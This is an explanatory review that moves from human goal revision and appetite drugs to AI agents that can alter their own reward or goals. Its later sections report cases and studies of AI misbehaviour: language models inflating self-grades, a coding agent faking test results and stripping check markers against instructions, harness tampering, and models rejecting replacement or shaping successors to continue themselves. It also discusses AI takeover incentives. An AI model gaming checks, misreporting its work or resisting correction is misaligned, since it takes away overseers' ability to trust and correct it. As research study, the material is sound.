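Klein (1991), in *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior*, replied that people keep lower goals because they serve higher ones. His example is a salesperson with a quarterly quota of $100,000 who sells only $20,000 in the first month. Cutting the quota to $60,000 would remove the gap, since three months at that rate would meet it. But the salesperson needs the full quota to earn a bonus, wants the bonus to help buy a house, and wants the house for the family. So the salesperson aims for $40,000 in each remaining month and perhaps plans to contact ten new clients a week. Klein expects people to abandon a goal only if they find another route to the higher one or decide that the goal is hopeless.

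This reply works only if the salesperson looks ahead. On the day the quota drops to $60,000, the sales gap disappears and the salesperson is no further from getting the house. Lowering the quota is a mistake because they will then sell less and lose the bonus. A realistic forager likewise keeps its hunger because losing it would hurt the forager later.

Locke had already considered the appeal to higher goals and thought it only moved the problem up a level, because someone who wanted only to reduce the gap between their goals and their situation could give up the bonus and the house as well. Klein partly conceded this, writing that the hierarchy ends in abstract standards such as moral principles and that control theory may not explain where those come from. He added that rival theories of work motivation don't explain it either.

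Control theorists have a better answer for hunger, because animals inherit their most basic bodily targets and can't lower them by learning. Locke argued that goals can't be inborn because nobody is born with ideas, but a target for blood glucose isn't an idea. His objection is stronger for goals such as sales quotas, which people can change at will.

Klein also doubted that people are as ambitious as Locke suggested. They often decide that a result is good enough and turn to something else. He argued that if people naturally set themselves hard goals, psychologists would never have needed to assign hard goals to raise performance.

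### How far people lower a missed goal

A 1993 experiment by Tubbs, Boehne and Dahl gives a rough idea of how far people lower a goal they have missed. Participants who were assigned a target of 45 on a task set themselves personal goals averaging 44.5, then scored about 25. If they had wanted only to close the gap between goal and score, they would have lowered their goals by nearly 20 points. They lowered them by about 6, to 38.2, which left about two-thirds of the gap open.

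*How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* (Theobald, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 results from 21 studies that measured both the gap between people's performance and their goal and how much they then changed the goal. People generally raised their goals after beating them and lowered them after missing them. The larger the gap, the more they tended to change the goal. The correlation was 0.51, which means the gap accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how much people revise.

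The correlation was 0.54 in results that covered only success and 0.43 in those that covered only failure. Few results separated the two, but chance would not easily explain the difference. People therefore seem somewhat more willing to raise a goal they have beaten than to lower one they have missed, the reverse of what Locke's gap-closer would do.

It also conflicts with control theory as Theobald and colleagues read it, which says that someone who falls behind should aim higher next time to catch up, and someone who gets ahead can ease off. The general pattern fits Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory better, in which success makes people more confident and so more ambitious, while failure does the opposite. Locke quoted Bandura in support of his objection, but Bandura's theory also implies that people will often lower a goal they have missed.

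People do sometimes try to catch up after a miss when their results add towards a fixed total. Fisher (1998), in *The Role of Goal Orientation in a Self-Regulation Framework*, describes a 1982 study by Campion and Lord of students who set target grades for their exams and for the course. Students who missed an exam target tended to lower the next one, especially after several misses. But some raised it to rescue their course grade, although Campion and Lord had expected bad results to bring targets down. Students tended to lower the course goal only after very bad or repeatedly bad results.

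Arithmetic can explain why one bad exam might raise a student's target for the next and several might lower it. Suppose she wants to average 80 over four exams, each marked out of 100, and scores 70 on the first. She now needs to average 83.3 on the other three. If she scores 70 again, she needs to average 90 on the last two. After a third 70 she would need 110, which is impossible, so her goal for the course no longer gives her a reason to aim high on the last exam.

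Theobald and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the two theories. Control theory would apply when results add up to a larger goal, and Bandura's theory when they don't, as when someone learns vocabulary with no fixed total to reach. The proposal is sensible but rests on little evidence, because few studies have varied whether results add up and most have used tasks where they don't.

Timing also affects whether people lower their goals. *Missing the mark* (Donovan and Williams, 2003) followed 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week season. Athletes who fell well short were more likely to lower their goals for the next competition and the season, especially in the second half, when they had fewer chances left to improve. Their response also depended on whether they attributed the shortfall to a lasting or a temporary cause, although later studies of such explanations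 have had mixed results.

### Are people escaping a bad feeling?

A person might lower a missed goal because failing feels bad. They would then be judging the edit by the signal they get afterward, as the hedonistic forager does. They might instead lower it because they no longer expect to reach it, in which case they would be updating a forecast.

Most of the evidence suggests that people raise or lower a goal according to how confident they are of reaching it. In an experiment by Tolli and Schmidt that Theobald and colleagues describe, participants solved anagrams and received feedback that the researchers had manipulated. Good feedback made them more confident and bad feedback less so, and their confidence predicted whether they raised or lowered their next goal. Bad moods have predicted these changes less well. Two studies by Ilies and Judge did not consistently find that failure led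 to unpleasant feelings, which then led people to lower their goals. In a 2021 study, students who missed their goals were angrier and took less pride in their work, and they then aimed higher.

People also lowered a goal less after failing when it was important to them, and some raised it. In a series of experiments on tasks that people value for their own sake, such as exercising or saving money, failure led to only small reductions. Failing at anagrams, which few people care about, led to large ones. An agent that wanted to stop feeling bad should lower important goals more, because failing at them presumably hurts more. The evidence is mixed, though, because two studies found that how committed people said they were to a goal made no difference.

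Lowering a target seldom removes the drive behind it. A runner who changes her target from 50 seconds to 52 still wants to run fast, and she will probably aim for 50 again if her times improve. Her target depends on what she wants and what she thinks she can do, and disappointing races mostly change her view of what she can do. This also explains why people raise targets as well as lower them. Studies of targets therefore provide little evidence about whether people would remove the drive itself.

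### Giving up a goal altogether

In psychology, goal disengagement means ceasing to pursue a goal and letting go of it, and goal reengagement means taking up a new one. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) pooled research on both from 235 studies and also covered flexibility, a general readiness to adjust one's goals to circumstances. The table gives the correlations. A negative number under distress means less distress.

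| | Distress | Wellbeing | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.12 | no clear link | −0.13 |
| Taking up new goals | −0.21 | 0.26 | no clear link |
| Flexibility about goals | −0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

People who let go of blocked goals are slightly less stressed, anxious and depressed, but they aren't noticeably happier or more satisfied with life. People who find new goals are happier and more satisfied. This is roughly what one would expect if a frustrated goal makes a life worse, a successful one makes it better and an abandoned one does neither. Fehige's antifrustrationism denies that view.

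The correlations are too weak to settle that argument. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the differences in distress between people. Letting go was also associated with slightly worse physical and social functioning, such as burnout. Most of the studies used questionnaires about how easily people give up goals in general. Only about a third followed people over time or ran an experiment, so the link may exist because less distressed people find it easier to let go. The link with distress was about the same size in the stronger studies, but the review rates the evidence overall as low to moderate.

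Several theorists add that people suffer when they stop pursuing a goal they still want. Someone who stops applying to medical school but still longs to be a doctor is like the thermostat with its gain set to zero, which still has an error but does nothing to correct it.

### Turning down hunger with a drug

Appetite-reducing drugs let people change a drive much more directly. After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which helps people feel full. Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, imitates this hormone for days at a time. Tirzepatide imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. Both drugs act partly on the brain.

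In a six-week trial published in 2025, Corby Martin and colleagues tested how tirzepatide affects eating in 114 adults who were overweight or obese. After three weeks, people on tirzepatide ate about 525 kilocalories less at a test lunch than people on a placebo. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and less temptation from food around them. Their scores for deliberately restricting what they ate didn't change. The drug therefore seems to have weakened the urge to eat without making people better at resisting it.

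Many users say that it also quiets "food noise", their name for constant, unwanted thoughts about food. A 2025 report from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania provides a little direct evidence from the brain. It describes a woman taking tirzepatide who had electrodes in her nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. For some months she had almost no episodes of preoccupation with food, and the electrical activity that had accompanied such episodes in other patients was low. Both the episodes and the activity returned while she was still taking the drug. Because she is a single patient, we can't tell how common this is or what caused it.

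Trials in which people stop taking the drug show that hunger itself outlasts the treatment. In SURMOUNT-4, which Louis Aronne and colleagues published in 2024, participants lost an average of 20.9% of their weight over 36 weeks on tirzepatide. The researchers then switched half of them to a placebo for a year. On average, someone who started at 100 kilograms would fall to 79, then either drop further to about 75 on the drug or climb back to about 90 without it. A review by West and colleagues in the *BMJ* in January 2026 pooled 37 studies of older and newer weight-loss drugs. It found that people regained about 0.4 kilograms a month after stopping, which would return them to their original weight in less than two years.

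The drug therefore acts more like the brake on a nesting hen's appetite than like a new set point stored in the body, although weight could also return under the dynamic equilibrium model, which has no set point. Under either explanation the drive remains, and a person has to keep taking the drug to suppress it.

### Which goal makes the edit?

Someone who takes semaglutide to avoid diabetes lowers their hunger because they want to stay healthy. Judged by hunger alone, the injection is a bad plan, because it leads to less food and smaller energy stores. People's use of these drugs therefore doesn't prove that a hungry agent will delete its hunger when it can. The wish to stay healthy prevails because it can shape the person's plans, leading them to see a doctor, pay for a prescription and inject themselves once a week, while hunger mostly affects what they do when food is near.

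The forager's curiosity could lead it to make the same kind of edit, but it would lose a hunger it needed, whereas many people with obesity have more appetite than is good for their health. The same drug would be dangerous for someone already underweight, and even a suitable patient may need a doctor to check that they are eating enough, because hunger is no longer a reliable warning.

Some people instead take the drug mainly because hunger and food noise are unpleasant, and they would want it even if they lost no weight. This comes closer to removing a drive just to stop its signal. But they are still acting on a wish for relief, which is different from a wish for food. An empty stomach can produce both wishes, but only the wish for relief is a reason to choose the drug over a meal.

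People who can't get enough food sometimes dull their hunger instead. Labourers in the Andes have long chewed coca leaves, which blunt hunger, to get through work on little food. This doesn't show that they would prefer the leaves to a meal, and the trials of weight-loss drugs don't test that either, because the participants had plenty to eat.

### Edits a person endorses

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to eat, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He imagined two addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants a different desire to govern what he does, so when he takes the drug, he does so against his will. The other is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a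 creature that acts on its strongest desire without caring which desire that is.

Many users of appetite drugs resemble the unwilling addict, except that they have access to a treatment. They want to eat, but they also want that desire to stop controlling their lives, so they take a drug to weaken it.

Frankfurt also noticed that people can want a desire without wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. Someone on semaglutide might similarly want to lose the desire for a second helping but still look forward to dinner, and if the drug dulled both, it would change more than they wanted.

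Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. He suggested that people whose preferences adapt tend to think less of what they can't have, while people who plan their character more often think better of what they can have.

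Taken literally, the fable of the fox and the grapes describes a fox who still likes sweet grapes but has come to believe, falsely, that these ones are sour. He has corrupted his sensor and left his goal unchanged. A fox who stopped liking grapes would have deleted the drive. Both foxes would walk away content, and an observer could tell them apart only by offering them plainly sweet grapes.

### Does the line hold?

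Frankfurt and Elster together suggest a distinction between an edit that a person endorses and an adjustment that happens unnoticed. The student who works out that she would need 110 on her last exam and settles for a lower course grade endorses the change. A classmate who fails the same exams and gradually comes to believe he never cared about grades has adjusted without noticing.

The line is harder to draw when the endorsement has itself adapted. A person might want a smaller appetite only because years of insults have taught them to be ashamed of eating. Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a second-order desire is still just a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the desire it opposes. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that no further question arises for them. That may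 describe how people stop doubting, but shame could also produce a decisive commitment.

Changing what someone wants can also make them approve of the change. The fox is glad not to have the grapes once he believes they are sour, and a person whose food noise has gone may find it hard to see why anyone would want it back. Approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the change was good. Asking the person beforehand avoids this problem, just as a realistic agent judges an edit by the goals it has before making it, but the person may not know what the change will be like.

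People can also endorse changes they didn't make deliberately. The runner's targets may drift towards the times she actually runs without her deciding to change them, and she would probably approve if someone pointed it out. A deliberate change can also cause others that the person doesn't notice. In a small trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took either low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide then drank less in a laboratory test and reported weaker cravings for alcohol. A person who took the drug only to eat less might also lose interest in wine and assume it was because they were getting older.

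Noticing a change is separate from endorsing it, and people can endorse a change to different degrees. A better test of endorsement is to tell the person what changed and why, give them back the option they had lost, and see whether they keep the change. The fox in the fable fails this test if he eats the grapes as soon as someone lowers the branch.

Appetite drugs make it unusually easy to test whether people endorse losing an appetite, because the old hunger returns when they stop taking the drug, so they can compare the two conditions while in each. Someone who wants the drug only while it is working may approve of it because of how it has changed them, and someone who wants it only while hungry may just want relief. The clearest endorsement comes from a person who has experienced both conditions and chooses the drug in each.

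## What do artificial agents do when they can reach their own reward or goal?

Artificial agents that can reach their own reward often raise it without doing the task, but the experiments so far don't show one considering its goal and deciding to delete it. Language models learn to inflate the grades they give themselves, and coding agents that rewrite their own software sometimes break the checks on their work. In both cases, a process outside the agent kept whatever scored well.

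Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents covers only self-modification, so it does not rule out tampering with sensors. A forager whose goal is a full reading on its energy gauge could refuse to delete that goal and still jam the gauge. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that an agent can gain reward by corrupting its data even when the designers specified the reward function correctly.

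### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box in 2011 to study agents that control what they observe. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box first. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program that the box uses to turn the real observation into the one the agent receives. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

They considered four agents that plan in the same way but value different things. The reward learner receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace that reward with 1, the maximum. It can do this before it is certain that the box exists. Write P for the probability it gives to the box and r for the reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P a step. Going without it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards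 in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

P > 1/(2 − r)

A forager that earns 0.6 a step would use it once P passed about 71%, and one that earns nothing would use it once P passed 50%. The forager replaces only the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world.

The goal seeker scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that score. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, reaching it is worth 1/1,024 and faking it is worth P/8, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent would then use the box even if P were only 1%.

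The prediction seeker scores a point whenever it correctly forecasts its next observation. It uses the box to feed itself a sequence so regular that its forecasts are never wrong. Like the goal seeker, it has to replace the whole observation, so it can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau think this resembles human drug use more than the reward learner's behaviour does, since the reward learner can still reason and observe.

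Only the knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box. It values ruling out possible worlds, and the box can only show it the output of its own program, so it has to observe the real world to learn more. This argument assumes an idealised agent that can foresee what each action would teach it.

A false reading can satisfy a hunger that depends on a gauge, but not this agent's curiosity. Replacing the hunger with curiosity would make the agent less prone to deceiving itself, but it would then look for food only to learn more.

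Blindness becomes dangerous if something in the world can destroy the agent. A goal seeker might look for somewhere safe before using the box, or might pursue its goal in the world instead. A prediction seeker has a harder choice, because watching for danger exposes it to observations it may fail to predict.

Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine's proof requirement wouldn't keep an agent away from the box, because an agent that values observed reward benefits from the box by its own standard.

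*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, presents the reward learner's choice in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest number the program can feasibly use. The designers made this tile worth far more than anything else on the grid, so the demonstration illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

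### Which designs have a reason to tamper?

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues worked out which kinds of agent have a reason to interfere with their reward. They drew each agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to alter its reward function only if a chain of arrows runs from an action through the function to the reward. The diagrams can rule out such a reason but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

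Their main example is a grid world in which the designer wants an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area. One setting determines the reward for each diamond, and another determines the reward for each rock. The settings start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. The agent can flip either setting by stepping on it, and if it visits the user, the user corrects both.

Suppose there is one diamond and there are two rocks. Delivering the rocks earns 2 a step under the initial settings, and delivering the diamond earns 1 under the corrected settings. If the agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1, it can deliver everything and earn 3.

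| Design | Reward function that scores a plan | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learner | Whichever is in place at each future step | Sets both values to +1 and delivers everything |
| Current function, with foresight | The present one | Avoids the user and delivers rocks |
| Current function, without foresight | The present one | Lets the user correct it and delivers diamonds |
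| Direct learner | The one the user intends | Visits the user early and delivers diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | The one the user would have set if the agent had followed a safe routine | Delivers diamonds |

The second and third designs are the realistic and ignorant agents under other names. To see why they don't inflate their rewards, write s for the state of the world, f for the reward function and R(s; f) for the reward that f gives to s. If f₀ is the present function, the agents add up

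standard: R(s₁; f₁) + R(s₂; f₂) + …

current: R(s₁; f₀) + R(s₂; f₀) + …

A standard learner can raise its total by rewriting f₂, because f₂ scores the second state. The lower sum doesn't include f₂, so rewriting it can affect that total only by changing what the agent does later. The design without foresight ignores that effect.

The direct and counterfactual learners plan ahead and still accept correction, because the user's feedback gives them information about the goal they are trying to serve. But a direct learner depends on its designer's assumptions about how feedback relates to what the user wants. If those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to learn a user's wishes might interrogate the user by force.

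An agent that scores plans by its present reward function can still feed that function false information. In a second grid world, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the camera. As one remedy, Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the picture. An agent that remembers taping the pictures knows it has no extra diamonds. A forager built this way would gain nothing from jamming its gauge, because it would know the gauge was jammed.

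For this to work, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the original agent would then encourage the opposite behaviour in the retrained version. An agent could also seek out beliefs that the function misreads.

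### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting let language models set their own rewards, which gave them an obvious opportunity to tamper. They first proved that if an agent can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, manipulation earns at least 1 − r more than honest work.

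They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two models with about eight and seven billion adjustable parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had three tasks:

- deciding whether a film review was positive or negative
- doing single-digit arithmetic
- summarizing a news article in one sentence.

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training program made the model's output more likely if its reward was above the recent average and less likely if its reward was below that average.

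In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The model graded itself in both of the last two conditions, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade set the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was only about 0.05. In the control condition, where the grade didn't set the reward, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. Letting Llama set its own reward therefore added about 0.37, less than half of the total inflation.

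Some of that 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts how much of a summary's wording matches a reference. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference, so a model that gave it a reasonable grade would look overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative. When the grade was the reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20.

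Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Llama mostly stopped doing the task, probably because its training no longer rewarded correct answers.

These models learned to inflate a signal, which is different from considering a goal and deciding to delete it. A model sometimes gave itself a high grade, which produced a high reward, and training made high grades more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that its grade determines its reward, doesn't compare futures with and without honest grading, and never wanted good summaries. The models had no way to edit the rule that turned grades into rewards. The experiment is therefore a case of wireheading, and it resembles the blind search of Powers's reorganization more than the choice of a hedonistic agent.

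Africa and Ting expect that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affect its training.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own software has more ways to affect its score than a model that only supplies a grade. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues kept the selection process out of the agents' reach, but one experiment showed that an agent could still corrupt the information the process used.

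The language model inside Zhang and colleagues' agents sometimes made up the results of software tests instead of running them. The researchers ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could evolve agents that didn't do this, scoring each new agent from 0 to 2. To detect invented results, they marked the record whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked whether the model had copied those markers into its own text. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored 2 after only two rewrites, but it had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the check couldn't detect the results the model was still making up.

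The comments in the agent's new code describe the change as a move to a more structured record, so the agent may not have meant to defeat the check. The selection process would have favoured the change either way. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when it wasn't hidden.

One example can't show how common this is. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar changes in the published records of five systems. A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools, memory and tests. They counted an edit as tampering if it broke any of seven conditions, such as keeping accurate records, staying within permitted files or measuring what a test is supposed to measure.

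| System | Rounds with tampering | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Some of these systems do not fully rewrite themselves. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new agents, and ScientistOne changes its workspace but not its own harness.

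The high rates don't mean that most rounds contained deliberate cheating, because the definition covers edits regardless of intent or whether they helped the agent, so it could include ordinary bugs. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, as their auditor. When they planted known edits in real code, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

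That error rate could matter a lot, because one round can contain many edits. If a clean round had ten edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag the round about 48% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since Wang and colleagues designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering, and most real edits would be easier to judge. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering. The table is therefore less reliable as a measure of exactly how often tampering occurs than as evidence that it occurs and that some systems are more prone to it.

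The last column is the most relevant to whether selection protects a goal. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some tampering from the first ten rounds was still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. Selection by test score removes edits that lower the score, but not edits that falsely raise it or damage something the test doesn't measure. A wild animal that jammed its hunger signal would starve, but a coding agent with a false score can keep producing offspring.

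Designers have tried different ways to protect the evaluation. The task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the agent not to modify tests or evaluation software, but the perfect scorer in Zhang's experiment had ignored a similar instruction. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, since agents may learn to exploit a fixed one. A new evaluator can take over only if it passes a check against ground truth that doesn't depend on any evaluator. That check has the same role as the inherited glucose target in reorganization, and both work only if the agents can't change them.

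### Models that write their own instructions

A language model can also change its behaviour by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to do this. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further changes were needed.

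Stroganov ran each model three times with no assigned goal, three times with the goal of creating a happier version of itself, and three times with the goal of creating a better version. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine, and when Stroganov extended one of the others, the model was still making changes after 101 rounds.

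The happiness mode comes closest to the choice facing a hedonistic agent, which would give itself the highest possible score and then have no reason to make more edits. GPT-5.1 behaved a little like this. In all three happiness runs, it kept adding permissions to have positive internal states, and its prompt grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. But it never declared itself finished. It had no happiness score to maximize, and giving itself permission to feel content doesn't show that anything inside the model changed.

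Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and remained there through many revisions. The models could edit only their prompts, not the weights in which training had stored their habits, so a model that deleted "honesty" might write it again in the next round. The persistence of these words therefore may not show that the models were preserving their goals. Stroganov also cautions that the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

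The models differed greatly in how strictly they judged their own edits. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4%. GPT-4o once called a new version a "remarkable evolution" when its changes were mostly to adjectives and section titles. An agent that approves almost everything it proposes could easily lose a goal by accident if it were able to edit that goal.

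### Would a model let someone replace its goal?

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that a model's answer depends partly on what it has learned to call "I". They trained versions of five openly available models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the process currently running, their family of related models, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what it is and when it would cease to exist, with nothing about what it should want or do.

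Hao and Ho then told each version that a maintainer proposed to permanently end or replace one of these things, with no effect on its performance, and asked it to approve or reject the plan. They separately asked it to rank what it would most like to carry over to a new deployment. The table gives the changes from the untrained models in percentage points, averaged over all five.

| The model identifies with | Rejects ending or replacing it | Ranks it first to carry over |
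|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 |
| Its running process | +52 | +45 |
| Its model family | +27 | +55 |
| Its goal | +8 | +46 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 |

A running process can't move to a new deployment, so the option in the ranking question was its conversation history and memory instead. For the model family, the option was an archive of earlier versions.

Training a model to identify with its goal made it much more likely to rank the goal first, but only slightly more likely to refuse a new one. Its resistance to changing the other things mostly fell. This pattern doesn't follow from the usual argument for goal preservation, which is that every foresighted agent has a reason to protect its goal, whatever it identifies with.

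Another result fits that argument better. Bostrom expected software to prioritize its goal over the survival of any one copy. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a deployment and handing its work to an identical one, the versions that identified with their goal approved 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models.

When the same versions could choose how to set up a more capable successor, they had it follow its operator in 46% of responses and made it a continuation of themselves in 44%. The untrained models had it follow the operator 96% of the time.

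These were all multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations. The models had no access to their own weights, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. A model might approve a new goal in such a test because it has learned to agree with maintainers, but might act differently if it had a long task to finish and a real way to prevent the change.

### Satisfying the drive instead

If developers can't remove an unwanted drive from an AI, they could try satisfying it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes this in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. Developers would give an AI almost anything it wants that costs them little, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. A decent person may steal food if there is no other way to eat, so stable societies try to give people honest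 ways to get it.

Suppose training has left an AI wanting high scores for their own sake. Its developers could promise it the maximum score on every task and use that score to update a copy that they never deploy. The AI would then get the signal it could otherwise have gotten by cheating, and it might put more effort into work that people find hard to check. This could be especially useful in safety research, where an AI that only wants to score well might produce something that looks convincing but doesn't work.

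To set the payment, developers would look for one that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wants most. If all its unwanted preferences are cheap to satisfy, it should then try to seize what it wants only if

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will pay

If it is 90% confident in them, it needs a success rate of about 89%, but at 50% confidence it needs just under 50%. Developers would therefore have to keep their promises even during experiments.

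They would also have to find out what the AI wants. In a small trial, Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of some cheap thing it wanted more. In one of two attempts the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it wouldn't choose. It denied having hidden preferences of the kind the proposal describes. That could be true, or the model could have learned that people disapprove of such preferences. Two attempts are too few to tell.

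Redwood Research acknowledges that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences could make some systems more dangerous. If nine-tenths of an AI's unwanted motivation is a desire for high scores and one-tenth is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves the desire for power driving its behavior. The AI would still lose its rewards if developers caught it, but that might not deter an AI that was confident of taking control. The proposal is therefore a temporary measure for systems that can't yet overpower their developers.

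Satisfied systems may also put in less effort. An AI that keeps trying after ten failures because it wants a better score might give up sooner if that score were guaranteed. Developers could train it to keep working, but that training might teach it to want more than the guaranteed score.

A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, suggests preparing for this before training starts. Developers would give the model a relatively harmless motivation that could explain any cheating, in the hope that flawed rewards would strengthen that motivation instead of a worse one. They could then satisfy it when people use the model. This would help only if the amount needed to satisfy the motivation stayed small, rather than rising as cocaine intake did in Ahmed and Koob's rats with long access.
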